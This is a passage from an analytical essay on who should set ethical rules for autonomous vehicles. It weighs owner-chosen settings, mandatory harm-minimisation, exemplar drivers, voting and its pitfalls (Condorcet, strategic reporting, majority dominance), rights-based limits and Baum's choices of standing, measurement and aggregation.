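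The students also rated the driving as more acceptable to them personally (5.7 on average) than for society (5.2). A designer who wants a rule for public roads would need to decide which rating to use. All the drivers in the study were human, so it provides no direct evidence of how people would judge an AV in the same traffic.

### Which findings hold up

The preference for humans over animals appears in simulators, on the Moral Machine website and in its slider data. The preference for saving more people is nearly as robust, and a large majority still held it when Bigman and Gray offered equal treatment as an option in the clearer wording. People consistently lean towards sparing the young over the old, but support for making this a rule depends heavily on the options they are given. Support for a passenger's self-sacrifice depends on who is answering and how likely the passenger is to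 die. The importance of traffic rules even changed direction between text and video.

Designers most need the less stable findings, since the stable ones are mostly obvious without a survey. Better experiments could make some of these less stable findings more useful. In a study of the gap between a car and a cyclist, researchers could tell participants that the car drives itself, show them the risk to each person, and offer an equal division of risk as an option, explaining what that means. They could then ask the same participants to judge the manoeuvre as the passenger and as the cyclist, and repeat the questions a few weeks later.

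## Should individuals or populations set rules for everyone on the road?

With a better experiment, a designer could find out how much room a particular person thinks a car should leave a cyclist, but would still have to decide whose answer to use. The answer could come from an owner who sets an ethical knob, an expert driver whom the car imitates, or a million voters, and all of them would be deciding how much danger other people face.

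### Risks that other people never accepted

Millar treats the owner's choice in the tunnel case as a decision about the owner's own death, but the child's life is also at stake. Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, develops this objection from Kant's principle that nobody may use another person merely as a means. A customer uses a delivery driver to get a pizza, and the driver uses the customer to earn wages, which is acceptable because both would agree to it. But the customer cannot presume that the driver would agree to be run over so that the customer's AV avoids hitting a truck. Bracanović expects most owners to choose selfish settings, and cites a poll in which 64% of participants said they would sacrifice even a child to save themselves.

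The Kantian wording does not fit most crashes. A car that swerves into a pedestrian to avoid a truck would save its passenger just as well if the pedestrian were not there, so it is not using the pedestrian to save anyone. The point about consent still applies, because the pedestrian dies under a rule that somebody else chose.

The best reply is that drivers already expose others to danger without asking them. Nobody could drive if they needed the consent of every pedestrian on the route. Most people accept these risks because they also benefit from the roads and because the law limits what each driver may do. A legal cap on the knob would similarly limit how far owners could favour themselves. This argument works well when people impose similar risks on one another, but less well for someone who only walks or cycles. If the cap lets owners count their own lives 1.5 times as much as a pedestrian's,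 the pedestrian bears the added risk and has no setting to choose in return.

### A prisoner's dilemma between owners

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that letting owners choose their cars' settings would leave the owners worse off too. They want governments to impose one setting on all cars, which Bracanović quotes as "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

Their model, as Pan (2022) summarises it in *Autonomous cars*, has three people in two cars. The expected number of deaths is 1 under the mandatory setting and 1.5 if the cars are selfish. These figures follow if one car holds two people and the other holds one, only one car's occupants can survive, and each car is equally likely to choose which. The person travelling alone then always dies under the mandatory setting, while under selfish settings one person dies half the time and two die the other half.

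The same assumptions give the risk to a single owner, whom Pan calls Johanna, if she is equally likely to be in any of the three seats:

| Johanna's risk of dying in a dilemma | Everyone else minimises deaths | Everyone else protects themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Johanna minimises deaths | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Johanna protects herself | 1/6 | 1/2 |

If everyone minimises deaths, Johanna dies whenever she is the one travelling alone, which is a third of the time. If she switches to self-protection, she survives the half of those cases in which her car chooses, so her risk falls to 1/6. If everyone else is already selfish, switching cuts her risk from 2/3 to 1/2. So whatever the others do, she gains by switching. But everyone else has the same reason to switch, and once they all have, each faces a risk of 1/2 instead of 1/3.

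Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Gogoll and Müller expect even owners who start with the unselfish setting to switch eventually, once they notice that others are taking advantage of them. Savulescu and colleagues agree that the market should not decide, and compare the problem to carbon emissions, where people also benefit from others' sacrifices without making their own. They would use incentives or even coercion if the public avoided the more ethical car.

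### What the argument assumes about traffic

The model has a dilemma only because the two cars hold different numbers of people. If each car holds one person, one person dies whether or not the cars use selfish settings. Many cars carry only their driver, so a mandatory setting would save fewer lives than the model suggests.

The mandatory setting reduces deaths overall, but Gogoll and Müller's stronger claim, that it is in everybody's interest, also depends on people being alone only part of the time or not knowing how they will travel. Someone who always travels alone would die in every one of these dilemmas under the mandatory setting, but in only half of them if everyone were selfish. For someone who always travels with a companion, the mandatory setting lowers the risk of death from one half to zero. In this model, anyone who is alone in more than half of their dilemmas is safer if everyone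 is selfish.

A mandatory setting can reduce deaths even if cars sometimes miscount people. If miscounting made them save the smaller group one time in five, the average would be 1.2 deaths, still fewer than 1.5. But a mandate is useful only if these dilemmas are common enough for the difference to matter and owners would otherwise choose the settings. Robotaxi passengers might have no setting to change. Even without a mandate, insurers could remove the temptation to choose selfish settings by charging more for them than they are worth to owners.

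The greatest uncertainty is whether people would still buy the cars. Savulescu and colleagues report an earlier survey in which participants rated their willingness to buy an AV from 1 to 100. A car that protected them and their families scored 50, while one that would sacrifice them had a median of 19. Participants also said they would be less likely to buy an AV if the government required the second kind. If AVs prevent many ordinary crashes and rarely face dilemmas, a mandate that delays their adoption could cause more deaths than it prevents.

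### One driver copied across a fleet

A car that copies its owner repeats that person's mistakes in one vehicle, while a car maker that copies one expert or admired driver repeats that driver's mistakes in every vehicle it sells. Suppose one driver in 100 turns across cycle lanes without checking, so that about 1 turn in 100 is unsafe in human traffic. A company that copies one of these drivers at random has a 99% chance of building a fleet that always checks and a 1% chance of building one that never does.

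The expected number of unsafe turns is the same in both cases, so copying one person isn't more dangerous on average, but it makes the danger much more concentrated. A cyclist in a city with the bad fleet would face the same mistake at every junction. Even a preference that seems harmless can have a large effect across a global fleet. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) cites a finding that the energy an AV uses per mile varies by 13% depending on how engineers program it.

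But copying one driver across a fleet also makes mistakes easier to correct. A developer can study the chosen driver before releasing any cars and can fix a bad habit in all of them with one update, while no government could retrain 1% of human drivers overnight. A formula from a committee or a vote would be repeated just as widely, so the fleet objection is a reason to test any rule carefully but gives little reason to prefer a population's rule to an individual's.

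### Who picks the good driver?

An exemplar is more useful than a random driver only if somebody can recognise good driving. Baum quotes an early proposal for machines that learn from "morally praiseworthy human behavior", but someone must first decide which behaviour deserves praise. If the exemplar's conduct defined good driving, driving drunk would count as good whenever the exemplar did it. Anyone who would reject the exemplar for driving drunk is already judging drivers by another standard.

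Zagzebski replies that we can recognise good people as we recognised water before chemistry. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because we have no equivalent of the chemical test. Chemists could test whether a sample was water, whatever people had called it, but if many people admire fast, confident driving, no similar test can show that they have admired the wrong person.

A more modest version avoids this circularity because the standard for choosing exemplars can be much simpler than what the car learns from them. The exemplars fill in the details of a standard that other people have set. For example, the developer could take the drivers whom cyclists and pedestrians nominate, reject anyone with a record of causing crashes, and learn from the rest when to wait, when to wave someone through and how to pass on a narrow road.

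Choosing the most skilful driver does not solve the problem either. A rally driver may be able to pass cyclists at a distance of 20 centimetres without ever touching one, but the cyclists would still be frightened. In everyday driving, skill and ethical behaviour overlap because a large part of skill is noticing what other people are about to do. They do not overlap in the tunnel case, because even perfect control of the car does not help anyone decide whether the passenger or the child should die.

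No single ethicist is a safe model, even though ethicists have thought more about such cases. According to Savulescu and colleagues, philosophers' intuitions also change with the wording of a question, and their backgrounds and experience may be highly unusual. Relying on them alone would replace the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few". Baum gives the example of the philosopher David Benatar, whose careful reasoning led him to conclude that people should stop having children. Baum accepts that such cases may be outliers. A company that followed a single ethicist couldn't tell whether it had picked an outlier.

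### Do a crowd's mistakes cancel out?

Combining many people's views should reduce the influence of outliers. Noothigattu and colleagues cite the idea that individual mistakes cancel out, which Condorcet's jury theorem supports only if voters are independent and more often right than wrong. Suppose three voters each independently have a 0.6 chance of finding the right answer. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

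0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

The 3 is there because any one of the three voters could be the one who is wrong. The majority does slightly better than a single voter. If each voter has only a 0.4 chance of being right, the same calculation gives

0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352

and the majority does worse than a single voter.

Real voters grow up with the same prejudices, so their judgments are not independent. Suppose that on three-quarters of questions each voter has a 70% chance of being right, and on the other quarter a shared prejudice lowers this to 30%. Each voter is still right 60% of the time overall. A majority of 101 such voters is almost always right on the first kind of question and almost always wrong on the second, so it is right about 75% of the time, compared with 98% if the voters were independent. Adding a million voters would not raise that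 figure. On the questions affected by the prejudice, a randomly chosen voter would be right 30% of the time, which is more often than the majority.

Mistakes on those questions may do the most harm. Drivers in Portland and Las Vegas yielded less readily to Black pedestrians, and averaging many such drivers would not remove the difference. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) makes the same point about the Moral Machine. If a culture values members of an ethnic minority less, the rules for its cars would reflect that.

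One remedy is to include people with different biases. Drivers may undervalue a cyclist's space and cyclists may undervalue a driver's time, so a mixed electorate could do better than either group. Savulescu and colleagues also treat agreement across cultures as some support for an intuition, if nobody has traced it to a bias. But people in every culture tend to favour their own group, so worldwide agreement can still reflect a shared bias.

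The theorem also assumes that a right answer exists. Baum points out that anyone who says crowds get better results needs a standard of "better" that does not come from the crowd. A government can measure whether a rule reduces injuries, but it has no comparable way to measure whether sparing a child matters more than sparing two adults.

### Outvoted road users

Even if nobody is prejudiced, a majority can set rules that suit itself. Feffer and Heidari model two groups whose members agree among themselves, and a car that follows the average of everyone's preferences. In their model, a 30% minority wins a smaller share of disputes as the groups disagree about more cases. It wins 28% of disputes when they disagree about a third of all cases, 26% when they disagree about half, and 13% when they disagree about five-sixths.

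Those figures assume that everyone answers honestly. Suppose 70 people want cars to pass cyclists with 1 metre to spare, 30 want 1.5 metres, and the survey accepts any answer from 0.5 to 2 metres. Honest answers average 1.15 metres. The 30 can raise the average to 1.3 metres by answering 2 metres. But the 70 can then lower it to about 1 metre by answering 0.57 metres, and the 30 can't raise it again because they are already giving the highest answer allowed.

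Feffer and Heidari prove a similar result for preferences with several features. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can report preferences that make the average match its own true preferences. If the two groups reach a stable pattern, where neither can do better by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. With a 30% minority, a stable pattern exists unless the groups disagree about more than roughly 86% of cases. Real voters are less united and less calculating than the proof assumes, though organised groups could come close.

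If the rule is set by the median preference instead of the average, no individual gains by exaggerating, but in this model the majority gets everything even when everybody is honest. Another method, random dictatorship, picks one voter at random and follows that person's preferences. Nobody gains by lying, and a 30% minority gets its way 30% of the time. However, it ignores everyone else's preferences, and economists have called it unattractive because it leaves too much to chance. A city could have each car follow a different randomly chosen resident, but cyclists would not know how much room the next car would leave. Random dictatorship treats minorities most proportionately, but it again relies on an individual reference person, so it faces the same objection that nobody else agreed to that person's rule.

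### What a vote may not decide

People who argue from human rights hold that some questions should not be decided by a vote, even a fair one. Savulescu and colleagues cite John Stuart Mill, who thought that people need protection from prevailing opinion as well as from governments. A right to equal treatment would do little for an unpopular group if the majority could vote to have cars spare that group's members last.

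Bracanović applies this to the mandatory setting too. Suppose the public votes to accept less individual autonomy in return for a lower risk of death. Bracanović thinks the vote would not make this trade right, just as a referendum could not settle whether capital punishment is right. Bracanović imagines a committee that uses a time machine to freeze a crash and decide at leisure whom to sacrifice. If the committee does not consult the people in the crash, it treats them merely as means, and so does a state that programs the choice in advance.

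Unlike the committee, a legislature does not know who will be in the crash, so the German ethics commission's comparison with vaccination would apply if the rule lowered everybody's risk equally. Bracanović would reply that lower risk is not enough, and illustrates this with John Harris's "survival lottery". In the lottery, a computer picks healthy people at random, and doctors kill each one for organs that save at least two others. This would reduce deaths, but most utilitarians would reject it because of the fear it would spread. Bracanović expects mandatory settings to have similar harmful side effects, but crash dilemmas may be too rare to frighten many people.

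Bracanović proposes a car with no rule for choosing one life over another. Such a car would still need a default action, and somebody would have to choose it. If it always brakes in its lane, for example, the people in that lane bear the risk. The proposal does rule out software that ranks the people in the different lanes.

Individual rights can bar a car's software from considering race or social status and still let the public vote on whether the car should leave a cyclist 1.2 or 1.5 metres of space, as long as 1.2 metres is safe enough. It is less clear whether rights or a vote should settle if a car may choose the action that saves more lives, because people who accept equal rights still disagree about whether choosing by numbers respects those rights.

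### Should the rule change at the border?

A car maker that wanted to follow public preferences would also have to choose which public. Savulescu and colleagues note that Moral Machine participants' strongest preferences differed by region. In the Eastern cluster, participants cared more about sparing people who were crossing legally than about sparing the young. In the Southern cluster, the preference for sparing high-status people was nearly as strong as the preference for sparing the young. A car driving from France, which is in the Southern cluster, to a country in the Western cluster might therefore have to change how it ranks people mid-journey.

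The software could easily switch ethical rules at a border, since it already has to switch speed limits. Clearances could reasonably vary between countries as speed limits do, and voters can hold their own government responsible for the result. But a visitor who dies under a country's rule had no vote there, and it is hard to see why crossing a border should lower the value of someone's life. Countries could share a ban on ranking people by personal characteristics and still set their own figures for clearance and speed.

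National laws leave much of this open. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, credits Germany with taking the worldwide lead through its 2021 act, but refers to the act's "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas. A national vote would keep a country from being outvoted by the rest of the world, but minorities within that country, such as cyclists, could still be outvoted by drivers.

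### Three choices that come before the data

Baum argues that there is no single view of society for engineers to find. Anyone who combines people's views has to make three choices first:

- standing, or whose views count
- measurement, or how to find out what those people's views are
- aggregation, or how to combine them

Suppose a town has 80 drivers who never cycle and 20 cyclists who never drive. The drivers leave cyclists 1 metre when they overtake, but say that a car should leave 1.3. The cyclists say 1.8. These invented figures support at least four different rules:

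| Whose views count | What researchers measure | How they combine it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | Conduct | Average | 1.0 m |
| Drivers | Judgement | Average | 1.3 m |
| Everyone | Judgement | Average | 1.4 m |
| Everyone | Judgement | Median | 1.3 m |
| Everyone | Judgement | Average of the two groups' averages | 1.55 m |

Nobody in the town changes their mind between one row and the next.

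A technical decision can settle who has standing, so the question is easy to overlook. A car that learns its driving style from its occupants gives no standing to anyone outside it, so it may learn to travel fast and pollute more. It is also hard to decide whether to include children. Elections leave them out because they may lack the judgement to vote, but about a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and children cross roads too. Baum also asks whether to include people who would train cars to drive dangerously, and who should decide which people those are.

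How values are measured matters because people often behave in ways they don't endorse. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learned from this person's driving would hurry, while one that relied on a questionnaire would save energy, and either design could be defended as following the person's real values. A designer who chooses the method by its result must first decide which result is better.

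For aggregation, Baum uses another of Condorcet's discoveries. Suppose three voters rank the ways a car could deal with a cyclist:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Pass close | Pass wide | Wait |
| Y | Pass wide | Wait | Pass close |
| Z | Wait | Pass close | Pass wide |

Two of the three voters prefer passing close over passing wide, two prefer passing wide over waiting, and two prefer waiting over passing close. Every option loses to another, so a majority vote can't settle the choice. Taking into account how strongly each voter feels could settle it, but that would require comparing the strength of different people's feelings.

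Kevin Baum and Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, distinguish this social aggregation from moral aggregation, which combines the values at stake in a decision. A car that followed a vote would need both, first combining voters' opinions to set its weights and then using those weights to add up the risks to the cyclist, the passenger and the oncoming driver. Someone could accept the vote and still object to adding up risks across people.

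Collecting more data cannot settle the three choices, because those choices determine what the data show. A town could hold a vote on whether cyclists should count, but it would first have to decide whether cyclists may vote. Seth Baum gives the example of women in the United States, who gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. In the later paper *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) adds that people can exploit these choices, for instance by counting only their allies or asking loaded questions. A car maker could do both by asking only its own customers whether they want to arrive on time.

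Baum concludes that designers cannot avoid ethical choices by deferring to society, and that this strengthens the case for starting from an ethical theory. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is weaker because, as Baum acknowledges, a utilitarian also has to decide who counts, for example whether people not yet born do. Baum also accepts that consulting the public can reduce how much designers impose their own views, which matters when the designers work for a company that sells cars. A legislature, rather than the company, could make the three choices in public, explain them and change them after an election, although earlier generations decided who may vote.
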